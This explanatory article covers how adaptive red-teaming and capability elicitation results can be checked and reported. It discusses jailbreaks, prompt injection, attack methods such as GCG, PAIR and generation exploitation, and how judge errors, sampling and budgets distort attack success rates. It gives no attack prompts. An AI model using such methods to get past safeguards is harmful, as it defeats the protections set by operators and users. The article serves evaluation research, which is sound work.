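# Reproducibility of Adaptive Red-Teaming and Capability Elicitation Results

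## Adaptive testing and the kinds of reproducibility

In adaptive red-teaming, an attacker looks for inputs that make an AI system misbehave, choosing each new input based on how the system responded to earlier ones. Capability elicitation tries to get the best performance a model can give on a task, often to find out whether the model has a dangerous ability. Checking the result of either is harder than checking an ordinary software test, because the steps are decided while the test is running.

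NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Two kinds of attack recur in the literature. A jailbreak is an input that the system's own user writes to get around restrictions on its output, such as its refusal of certain requests. A prompt injection exploits the way an application combines its own trusted instructions with untrusted text in a single input. The attacker may plant that text in a document or web page that the system will read.

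### The search loop

Red teaming and elicitation share the same structure. An attacker, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, proposes an input. The target is the AI system under test, including its system prompt (its operator's standing instructions), settings, tools and filters. It responds, and a judge, also human or machine, decides whether the response achieves the goal, for example one particular forbidden answer. The attacker then revises the input and tries again until a stopping rule (a first success, an exhausted budget or the tester's decision) ends the search. Each input with its response counts as one attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as a four-step loop of this general kind, whether the attacker is an optimisation algorithm, a language model that learns from rewards, or a person.

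Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe one round of such a search in detail in *CART*. Their program keeps a record of every attempt. At the start of a round, it checks the target's past results in each risk category, picks a category and a strategy, and may retrieve a known test case as a starting point. A language model writes the new test, the target answers or acts, and a judge model gives a verdict with reasons, a severity rating and a confidence level. The program converts the verdict into a risk score, stores the full record, and updates its profile of the target's weak points to guide later rounds.

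In elicitation, the tester mostly changes the set-up around the model. A model that fails a programming task may have lacked a tool, misread the format of a reply or run out of attempts. The tester fixes whatever looks fixable, often in the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop for working through a task), and runs the task again. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities have to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, and that prompts and tools can raise performance after training. The resulting score reflects both the model and the set-up. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a statement about a model's capabilities that leaves out how they were elicited is really a statement about a testing configuration.

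A fixed test suite, by contrast, gives every target the same items, chosen in advance. Most benchmarks are of this type; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. Item 40 is the same whatever the target answered to item 39, so anyone who has the items, the settings and the judge can run the suite again. In an adaptive search, the tester can specify only the procedure in advance, because each attempt depends on the responses before it. One different answer early on can change what the attacker tries next, and two runs of the same program may soon have no inputs in common.

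Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write that procedure, for jailbreaks, as a function:

T: (L₀, D₀, J₀) → {τ₁, …, τ_K}

Here the attacker searches against the system L₀, using the set of requests D₀ and guided by the judge J₀. The output is a set of K transformations, each of which turns a plain request into an attack. Changing the system, the requests or the judge may change this set, even if the code of T stays the same. Testers may then use the attacks on L₀ or on another system. Success on another system is called transfer.

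Fixed and adaptive testing also build on each other. Zhang and colleagues start many of their searches from fixed test cases, and propose turning new findings into fixed tests for later versions of a product. But fixed attacks become outdated. Nasr and colleagues object that many evaluations reuse attack texts that worked on earlier models. They broke twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, though most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

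### Four ways to check a result

A person who doubts an adaptive result can do four different things about it.

- Replay: give the recorded input to the target again and see whether the failure recurs.
- Repeated search: run the whole search again from the start, with the same kind of attacker, budget and stopping rule, and see whether it ends in a similar way.
- Independent replication: have another team look for a similar result with attack tools and a judge of its own.
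- Comparison: set the result beside another, and ask which target is weaker or which attacker is stronger.

These checks require different materials. A replay requires the exact input, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and access to the same target under the same settings. The checker doesn't need to know how the attacker found the input. To repeat a search, the checker needs the attacker itself, its starting material and its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports simulations in which changing only the instructions altered both the attacks an automated attacker wrote and the harms found.

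Replay and repeated search can also give different results. If a developer has blocked one wording without fixing the underlying weakness, the replay fails while a new search succeeds. But an attacker may find by chance an input that works every time, and ten new searches may never find it again.

Comparison requires the most detailed records, since both results have to measure the same thing under similar conditions. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that published studies differ in their test prompts, attack budgets and implementation details, and often don't document these choices. Researchers who want a fair comparison must then rerun the older methods in their own set-up.

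### Repeatable, reproducible, replicable

Scientists have terms for distinctions of this sort but don't agree on what they mean. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the range of terms "bewildering" and finds several incompatible definitions of reproducibility and replicability. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team "reproduces" a result when it uses the original authors' code and materials, and "replicates" it when it develops its materials independently.

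The new ACM usage is close to that of the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). That report defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as consistent results from studies that each collect their own data on the same question. Repeatability, in the science of measurement, is narrower and applies when one operator repeats a measurement with the same equipment, under constant conditions and within a short time.

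Machine learning has its own variants of these terms. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) records the phrase "independently reproducible" for an outcome that is statistically similar when someone reimplements the algorithm, which the ACM would now call replication. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, does not distinguish reproducibility from replication, and instead defines degrees of reproducibility by how closely the results must match. The strictest degree requires the same outcome. A looser degree allows a different outcome as long as the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, and the loosest requires only the same conclusion. For a red-team search, the same outcome would mean the same responses from the target, which an adaptive search will seldom produce. Two searches that find different inputs can still support the same conclusion,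 that the target is vulnerable to a certain kind of pressure.

Taken strictly, the National Academies' definition of "reproducibility" covers only a small part of red teaming, which is recomputing a score from stored responses. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement from such recomputation in many cases. Anyone who sends an input to the target again is collecting new data. Gundersen sees little value in rerunning the same program on the same hardware, since the only change is who pushes the button. His remark applies better to deterministic code than to a language model behind an online service, which may answer the same input differently an hour later and whose provider may have altered it in the meantime.

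No existing vocabulary fits an adaptive search exactly. The most practical approach is to use "reproducibility" as the general term and name each check after what the checker does: replay, repeated search, independent replication, or comparison. "Replication" then always implies another team using its own tools, as it does in the ACM's terminology.

### Three claims from one search

The tester's claim determines which of these checks matters. Suppose a tester writes 100 goals, each a forbidden answer to elicit, and runs one automated attacker against one target. The attacker makes up to 20 attempts at each goal and moves on after the first success. It reaches 30 goals, in an average of 8 attempts each, and uses all 20 attempts on each of the other 70. The run takes 30 × 8 + 70 × 20 = 1,640 attempts.

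The tester can claim that a particular failure is possible, such as this target giving forbidden answer number 17. One genuine transcript is enough to establish this if it records the target's version and settings and the response really contains the forbidden content. The 70 goals the attacker missed don't affect the claim, and neither does the attacker's skill or luck. The natural check is to replay the transcript. If the replay doesn't reproduce the failure, the target may have changed or may fail only occasionally, but the original failure still happened.

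The same run can be reported as a 30% success rate (30 of 100 goals) or a 1.8% success rate (30 successes in 1,640 attempts), so for anyone to check the rate, the tester has to state the unit, the limit of 20 attempts per goal, the goals and the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming once produced mainly qualitative findings and now increasingly produces rates. They distinguish two readings of a rate. The descriptive reading is that this attacker reached 30 of these 100 goals. The inferential reading is that the attacker would reach about 30% of goals of this kind, and it requires the tester to also state the wider set of goals from which the 100 came. Neither reading gives the rate of failure among ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues make this reservation about their own figures because their search deliberately concentrates on the places where the target is weak.

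For the other 70 goals, the tester has a null result, meaning the search ended without a success. The 1,400 transcripts from these searches show that those inputs failed, but whether they show anything more depends on the quality of the search. To assess the search, a reader must know who or what the attacker was, what material it started from, how its attempts varied, how long it went on, and why it stopped. The judge matters too, because one that misses successes will produce false null results.

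A short search can miss a goal that the attacker is able to reach. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker making 20 attempts would still fail in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of runs. Attempts in an adaptive search are not independent, so the figure is only a guide, and a better attacker might reach the same goal immediately. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no empirical test can prove a defence robust; a tester can at most try hard to break it and fail.

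Elicitation has the same asymmetry, because completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may only reflect a poor set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability score as a lower bound that an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power may exceed. It asks developers to publish the elicitation conditions along with the score.

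### A finding that nobody can retrace

A harder case is a human expert who gets a target to make a forbidden tool call on the third day of trying. The expert saved the final conversation and the target's settings, but kept no record of the failed attempts and cannot say which ideas led to the success. The comparison table in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which tests automated attackers, is too coarse in listing manual red teaming as simply not reproducible.

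A checker can still replay the conversation, because replay requires only the transcript. But the expert wrote each message in response to the target's previous reply, so if the target now answers the expert's second message differently, the third may no longer make sense. The checker can submit the whole recorded history, including the target's old replies, or send the expert's messages one by one. These are different tests, so the checker should state which one they ran.

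Nobody can repeat the search exactly, because the original expert now knows the answer and a second expert is a different attacker. A laboratory could recruit twenty comparable experts, give each the same instructions and access and three days, and count how many succeed. That would be a useful test of how such experts fare against the target, but even if all twenty failed, the original transcript would still be valid.

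Independent replication is possible at the loosest of Gundersen's degrees. Another team can try to obtain the same forbidden tool call by its own methods. If it succeeds, the weakness does not depend on one person's wording. If it fails, the team should describe how it searched when it reports the null result.

The result allows very little comparison between targets. The expert can try the saved conversation on a second target, but that tests whether the attack transfers, not which target is harder to break. Three days is a rough budget, but one success in that time is almost no evidence of how long the next would take, and a success rate can't be calculated without a record of the failed attempts. A complete log would have made some comparison possible, even if the expert couldn't explain any of it, because it would show the number, order and timing of the attempts.

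The finding is still worth keeping, because the transcript fully supports the claim that the failure can happen. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues still considered human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence, and a rule that admitted only repeatable searches would exclude their work. But if the expert had given up on the second evening, the same work would have ended in a null result. The weakness would have remained, and there would have been no record from which anyone could tell how thorough the search had been.

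## What an attack success rate measures

The tester with 100 goals could report the same run as 30% or as 1.8%. The same choice arises in a real public prompt-injection competition, where the 8,648 successes are 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions but 3.2% of the 271,588 chats. Researchers still compare attack success rates to show that one target is safer than another, or that a new attack is stronger than an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates often can't support such conclusions.

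### The argument

Their argument comes from measurement theory, the part of social science that asks whether a number really captures the concept behind it. It has five steps:

1. People who compare two success rates usually want a general conclusion, such as "target A is safer than target B".
2. Such a conclusion needs the inferential reading of a rate: the reported figure serves only as an estimate of the probability that attacks of a certain kind succeed on goals of a certain kind.
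3. The probability has no definite value until someone specifies a threat model: what counts as success, which goals matter, and under what conditions the attacker works.
4. Two rates support a comparison when the underlying probabilities are comparable ("conceptual coherence") and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability ("measurement validity").
5. Many published comparisons lack one or both of these.

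Chouldechova and colleagues explain the idea with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Anyone who calls the new treatment superior on this evidence assumes, among other things, that three-year survival is a good test of superiority, regardless of side effects or cost. If the researchers had counted two-year survival for one group and three-year survival for the other, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues find the equivalent mistake in well-known jailbreak studies.

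In symbols, a threat model is a triple (s, 𝒟, 𝒞). The function s returns 1 if a response really achieves the goal and 0 if it does not. 𝒟 is a probability distribution over goals, and 𝒞 covers the attacker's resources, information and other constraints. For an attacker who gets one attempt at each goal, the quantity to estimate is

α = P[s(R; P) = 1],

where P is a goal drawn from 𝒟 and R is the target's response to the attack on that goal. Nobody can observe α directly. The tester uses a finite list of goals in place of 𝒟 and a judge in place of s, and reports the share of the listed goals that the judge marks as reached.

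A success criterion can be precise and still reveal nothing about safety. For example, a tester could define failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly. Using the same procedure on two models also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained the newer model on the test items, the test no longer measures the same thing in both. Sometimes the procedures have to differ. A tester looking for toxic speech in both English and French, for instance, needs separate prompts and judges for each language.

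### One sample against the best of 392

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one attempt and a forbidden answer on the next. A tester who makes one attempt per goal therefore estimates a different probability from a tester who makes hundreds.

The main case in the paper is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. Its target, Llama 2 13B Chat, is long out of date, but the way the study counted successes is still instructive. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack, generation exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the target samples words. They reported 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that searches step by step for a string of text to add to the request.

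For each goal, Huang and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and took a single response to the final string. For their own attack, generation exploitation, they drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model instead of the judge to pick the response lowers the success rate only modestly. So generation exploitation in effect reached a goal if any of its 392 responses succeeded, whereas GCG was judged on a single response.

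The difference is very large for goals on which the target seldom fails. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

Such a goal contributes almost nothing to a one-sample rate and almost a full success to a best-of-392 rate. A fairer test would have judged responses to 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its search. Without that test, the two figures don't show which attack is better. (The reverse result would have been informative. Extra attempts can only raise the share of goals reached, so if GCG had won with its single response, it would also have won with 392.)

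Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the settings mattered by rerunning the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful requests, this time drawing 49 responses under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-sample rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The best-of-49 rate, however, rose with temperature.

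For example, suppose there are 100 goals and two settings. Under the first setting, the attack always succeeds on 20 goals and never on the other 80. Under the second, it succeeds 20% of the time on every goal. Both settings have a one-sample success rate of 20%. With 49 attempts per goal, the attack succeeds at least once on 20 goals under the first setting and on practically all 100 under the second, since 1 − 0.8⁴⁹ is above 0.9999. The experiment showed a milder version of this effect. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it slightly above zero on many others, and repeated sampling turned those small chances into successes.

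The number of attempts also affects the baseline against which researchers compare jailbreaks. A large study by Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per goal but sent each unaltered request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unaltered requests had a success rate of 0.31, and the best jailbreak had 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. Most of the other published jailbreaks had scored below 0.6 on Llama 2.

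The gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is hard to interpret because the two studies used different judges, and temperature 2.0 is twice the highest temperature that Huang and colleagues tried. But the result is strong enough to support Chouldechova and colleagues' proposed rule that a jailbreak that gets many attempts should have to beat plain resampling with the same number of attempts.

### Several rates from one log

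An attack success rate depends on other choices besides the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker has five templates, each of which can turn any request into an attack, and tries each template once on each of ten goals. Template A succeeds on four goals, B on three, C on two, D on one and E on none. Some goals are reached by more than one template, so the templates together succeed on seven different goals.

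| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts among all attempts | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Goals reached by the best single template | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Goals reached by at least one template | 7 of 10 (70%) |

All three are legitimate summaries, and authors call each of them an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some authors use even the more specific label "Top-1" for the kind of figure in the second row, while others use it for the kind in the third.

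The 40% may also overstate how well template A would do on ten new goals. The tester chose it because it did best on these ten, so part of its lead is probably luck. The more templates a tester tries, the larger this effect becomes. A report should therefore state whether the attacker developed its attacks on the same goals that produced the rate, and whether it developed them against the same target.

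Readers often can't find out which rule a study used. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. They ran new experiments partly because the logged data were not detailed enough to recalculate the old rates.

Developers' own reports can have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines a result that Anthropic published for Claude 2. The model gave a response that was worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 harmful prompts. The 95% confidence interval for this per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The per-response rate would be more relevant to users, since they receive individual responses, but nobody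 can calculate it from the published figures.

The better way of counting depends on the purpose. Beyer and colleagues point out that an attacker with little money may do best with many cheap attempts that each have a low chance of success, but that a provider could spot and block these near-identical requests more easily than a single well-made one. A curve of success rate against number of attempts shows both the risk from an attacker who must succeed on the first attempt (the one-sample rate) and the risk from one who can keep trying (the best-of-many rate).

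### Goals that fit the claim

Even with matching counts, a rate can measure the wrong thing if the goals are badly chosen. The 160 requests in the study by Chu and colleagues were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. In some categories, such as adult content, the targets complied with 80% to 94% of the requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that this was because many were harmless. One was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works.

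They examined the category of political activities most closely, because Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded there more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Complying with one of the ten requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model *could* do something rather than asking it to do it. A model that answers "yes, tell me more about your campaign" has not broken the policy, but a judge looking for refusals would count the answer as a successful jailbreak.

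This also undermines comparisons between types of harm. If a target fails on 60% of the goals about crime and 30% of those about hate speech, the crime goals may be easier to achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of goals were representative samples of what users ask.

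The precision of an attack success rate also depends on the number of goals. Beyer and colleagues note that most jailbreak datasets contain between 100 and 500 harmful requests, and that some studies use only 40 or 50. With 75 successes on 150 goals, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if the target always gives the same answer to a given prompt and new goals are of exactly the same kind. Beyer and colleagues also concede that there is a case for small datasets, because attacks are expensive to run and 50 goals are enough to reveal a large effect.

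### Errors by the judge

Judges make two kinds of mistake, missing real successes and counting failures as successes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. With one attempt per goal, the rate that a tester should expect to report is

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

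where α is again the true probability of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally vulnerable targets can get different scores from the same judge. Both targets have a true success probability of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. These figures determine the judge's error rates. Out of 100 goals, attacks succeed on 50 for each target. On the first target, the judge recognises 45 of the 50 successes (TPR 0.90) and wrongly counts 15 of the 50 failures as successes (FPR 0.30), for a total of 60. On the second, it recognises 38 successes (TPR 0.76) and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes (FPR 0.16), for a total of 46. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each target, but most are false alarms on the first and misses on the second.

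Reporting only that the judge is "80% accurate" would hide this problem. An imperfect judge can still rank targets correctly, however. If its TPR and FPR are the same on both targets, the expected difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). As long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, the expected scores are in the right order, but the gap between them is smaller than the true gap.

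In practice the error rates do differ. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used both a rule-based judge and a ChatGPT judge. The rule-based judge gave the attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. The same study found that both kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

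Beyer and colleagues describe a comparison in which the gap between two models nearly disappeared when people replaced the automated judge. An OpenAI study had tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The automated judge rated about 274 of o1's responses and 247 of Claude's as safe, numbers that Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart. If the models were equally safe, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Human judges rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's as safe, a difference well within chance. The automated judge had underestimated the safety of both models, but Claude's by much more. Beyer and colleagues add that the OpenAI study's overall findings still stand because they also rest on larger internal datasets.

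Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false positives on the attack success rate. Suppose every attack on a target fails, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of responses as successes. If the errors are independent, the judge will report at least one success on about 40% of goals after 50 attempts each, and on 98% after 392. Errors on the same goal are probably correlated, so the real inflation may be smaller, but Beyer and colleagues are right to ask that studies with many attempts account for it. The 0.83 that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained by resampling may include some of this inflation.

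### How far judges disagree

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested the effect of changing only the judge. They used Garak, an open-source scanner that sends many attack prompts to a model and reports a success rate for each category of attack. Most of Garak's built-in judges follow simple rules, such as searching a response for typical refusal phrases. Erez and colleagues ran 25 attack categories against three models, three times each, with up to 100 prompts per category and the temperature at 0. They collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses and had a language model, Grok-4.1, also judge them.

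The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across the categories. To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in those 22 categories. Garak's own judges agreed with these labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. Erez and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge can move a reported rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst case, since they calculate the range as if all of a judge's errors went the same way.

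The disagreement is convincing evidence that the rates depend on the judge. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence because the reference labels come from another language model. Both language models worked from a general description of a successful attack, while Garak's rules are specific to each category, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success. One of the study's authors labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This is reassuring, but the remaining 7% is not far below the 11% error rate attributed to Grok-4.1.

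Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale when they ran 10 attacks against 25 models and compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million responses. One judge was consistently stricter, but the gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. This variation could distort rankings more than a constant gap would.

Neither of these studies shows how often the judges are wrong by human standards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the same research group as Beyer and colleagues, comes closer. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with several methods and kept only responses that an automated judge had classified as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and found only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses,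 four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance.

That result comes from a difficult sample. Every response in it had already been marked as harmful by one judge, so it contained none of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Accuracy over a whole test would be higher. But an attack success rate counts the responses that a judge marks as harmful, so errors among those matter most.

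The researchers also corrected the success rates by multiplying each one by the share of judge-approved successes that people confirmed. In the example they highlight, an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request went from the highest rate to the lowest. The correction removes false positives but can't restore successes that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had rejected. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong.

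### Correcting a rate

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the expected rate can be turned round. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

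For the two targets with scores of 0.60 and 0.46, it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears.

Testers have to estimate the error rates from human-labelled responses, and a small set of labels leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the method of Lee and colleagues gives the first target a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 59%, even with an unlimited number of goals.

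Human labelling is slow, so a tester may want to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct every target's score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can be worse than no correction. Applying the first target's error rates to the second gives (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60 ≈ 0.27. The tester would report 50% for the first target and 27% for the second, although the two are equally vulnerable, and this gap is wider than the one between the uncorrected scores.

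Fiedler found an actual reversal when two models answered exam-style questions and a third model judged their answers. On biology questions, the difference between the judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A correction that used shared error rates ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. Fiedler's example does not involve jailbreaks, but the formula is the same, and a judge's error rates are even more likely to differ between targets when attacks distort the targets' outputs. A tester therefore needs some human labels for every target, and for every attack if the report compares attacks.

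### Details of the set-up

Besides the judge, other parts of a test can change the success rate even when the attack and the model stay the same. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 goals against Llama 3.1 8B, making small variations that a careful researcher might not mention, such as in the exact conversation format, the model's numerical precision and the filter for invalid text. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, it fell to 47%. In another experiment, on Llama 2, mishandling a single invisible space at the start of the response reduced the rate from 91% to 63%.

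Beyer and colleagues acknowledge some arguments against their position: judges keep improving, no other method works at the same scale, and machine learning has advanced quickly in other areas with poor metrics, such as image generation. These are a fair defence of using noisy rates to guide research, where later work can correct a mistaken ranking. They are less persuasive when a company or regulator has to make a decision about one model from a single number.

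### When the aim is an existence proof

Many red-teamers would reply that they look for examples of failure so that developers can fix them, and that a success rate is a by-product, not something they set out to measure. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cites a warning from earlier writers that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may discourage people from sharing what they find. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the point and exempt work that produces "existence proofs", which are examples showing that a failure can happen.

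A transcript can be enough to support a claim that a failure is possible, but the success criterion still matters. A transcript in which a model explains website subscriptions proves nothing about safety, however the tester obtained it.

The reply does not hold when someone uses the results to rank targets, to show that a new version is safer, or to argue that failures are rare. In Kaur's calculations, a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and a tester tries 520 independent prompts. Seeing no failures would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Seeing one failure would prove that the model can fail, but it would also favour the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would normally produce around five failures.

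If failures are rarer, and the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. One failure in the 520 shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. Kaur treats an entire adaptive search as a single trial, so an expert who makes 520 adaptive attempts without success has one null result.

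### What a report has to state

A report needs to give the number of goals, their source and the reason for any selection. It should identify the wider set of goals they represent, if any, and define success precisely enough for another person to apply the definition to a response. Someone should also have checked that complying with each request would be a violation.

To understand how an attack success rate was calculated, readers need the numerator and denominator as whole numbers, with the unit of each. They also need the number of attempts allowed per goal, the rule for combining attempts into one verdict, and the settings used to generate the target's responses. If the attacker developed its attacks on the same goals or chose the best of several methods afterwards, the report should say so.

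A report of an attack success rate should identify the judge's model or rules, its instructions and its threshold for success. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the judge's error rates broken down by target and by attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest at least checking about 100 responses manually for each new attack or defence, and reporting results from more than one judge. The manual check should include responses that the judge marked as unsuccessful attacks, because otherwise the tester can estimate false alarms but not misses.

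The tester from the earlier example could meet most of these requirements in a few lines: "The attacker reached 30 of 100 goals, with up to 20 attempts per goal and a stop at the first success, for 1,640 attempts in total. We wrote the goals ourselves and do not claim they represent any wider set. A language model judged every response. Two people then checked all 30 successes and a random 200 of the 1,610 responses marked as failures, and we list their corrections." If the tester also attached the definition of success, the settings and the judge's instructions, a reader would know what the 30% refers to and could decide whether another team's figure is comparable.

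## Search budgets and stopping rules

The tester in the running example allowed 20 attempts per goal and moved on after the first success. Both choices affect the 30% success rate. With 100 attempts per goal, the attacker would probably have reached more of the goals, even though the target was no weaker.

### Units of budget

A tester can limit a search by attempts per goal, tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write), money, computing time or hours of human work. Two searches with equal budgets in one unit can differ greatly in another.

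Attempts are the easiest unit to count, but the computation each one requires varies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreak methods on the same 50 requests. With the string-search attack GCG, they judged one final response per request. With PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after a failure, the target model produced up to nine. GCG appears to need less computation by this count, but it ran for 250 steps with 512 candidate strings per step, or about 128,000 candidates per request. PAIR needed only a few extra calls to the model that rewrote the requests and to another that judged the responses.

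Measuring a search budget in tokens accounts for the length of inputs and responses, and capability testers often set their limits this way. But a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. Measuring the budget in money puts everything on one scale, but the amounts stop being comparable when prices change or when another team runs the same search on computers it already owns. Computing time depends on the hardware.

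Human effort is even harder to convert into a search budget. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with the participants in a red-teaming competition on 29 scenarios. They counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded within a given number of queries, and found that people needed fewer queries than the automated search. But several hundred people may have tried the same scenario, whereas the automated search ran once. People who work the same number of hours can also differ in skill. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, one did better than the automated search and two did worse.

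Some of the work in an attack happens before the first counted attempt. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), an attacker has a library of 30 ready-made attacks and may try five of them on each request. The attacker chooses which to try first from each attack's past success rate on 50 other requests. Measuring those rates means testing 30 × 50 = 1,500 combinations of attack and request, none of which count towards the limit of five. The attacker can reuse the rates on later targets, so the preparation per target falls as the number of targets grows. A report should therefore state the amount of preparation separately. The study itself separates the tokens used for attacks from those a language model uses to choose their order.

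### Success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

It is tempting to measure the average success rate per attempt over many goals and put it into this formula. As in the earlier example of two sampling settings, however, the average hides how the chances are spread over the goals, so the result can be badly wrong. Here are two sets of 100 goals, both with an average of 2% per attempt:

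| Attempts per goal | All 100 goals at 2% | 10 goals at 20%, 90 at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

In the second set, the attacker soon reaches the ten weak goals and then makes no further progress. For n goals with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected share reached within k attempts is

S(k) = 1 − (1/n) Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, a set of goals with different values of p leaves at least as many failures as a set in which every goal has the average p. Using the average p in the formula therefore gives an upper bound on what plain repetition could achieve, and the true figure may be far lower.

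Adaptive attempts are not independent, so their success rate can be higher or lower than independent attempts would give. An attacker that learns from refusals may improve with each attempt, while one that keeps rewording the same bad idea may gain nothing from fifty more attempts.

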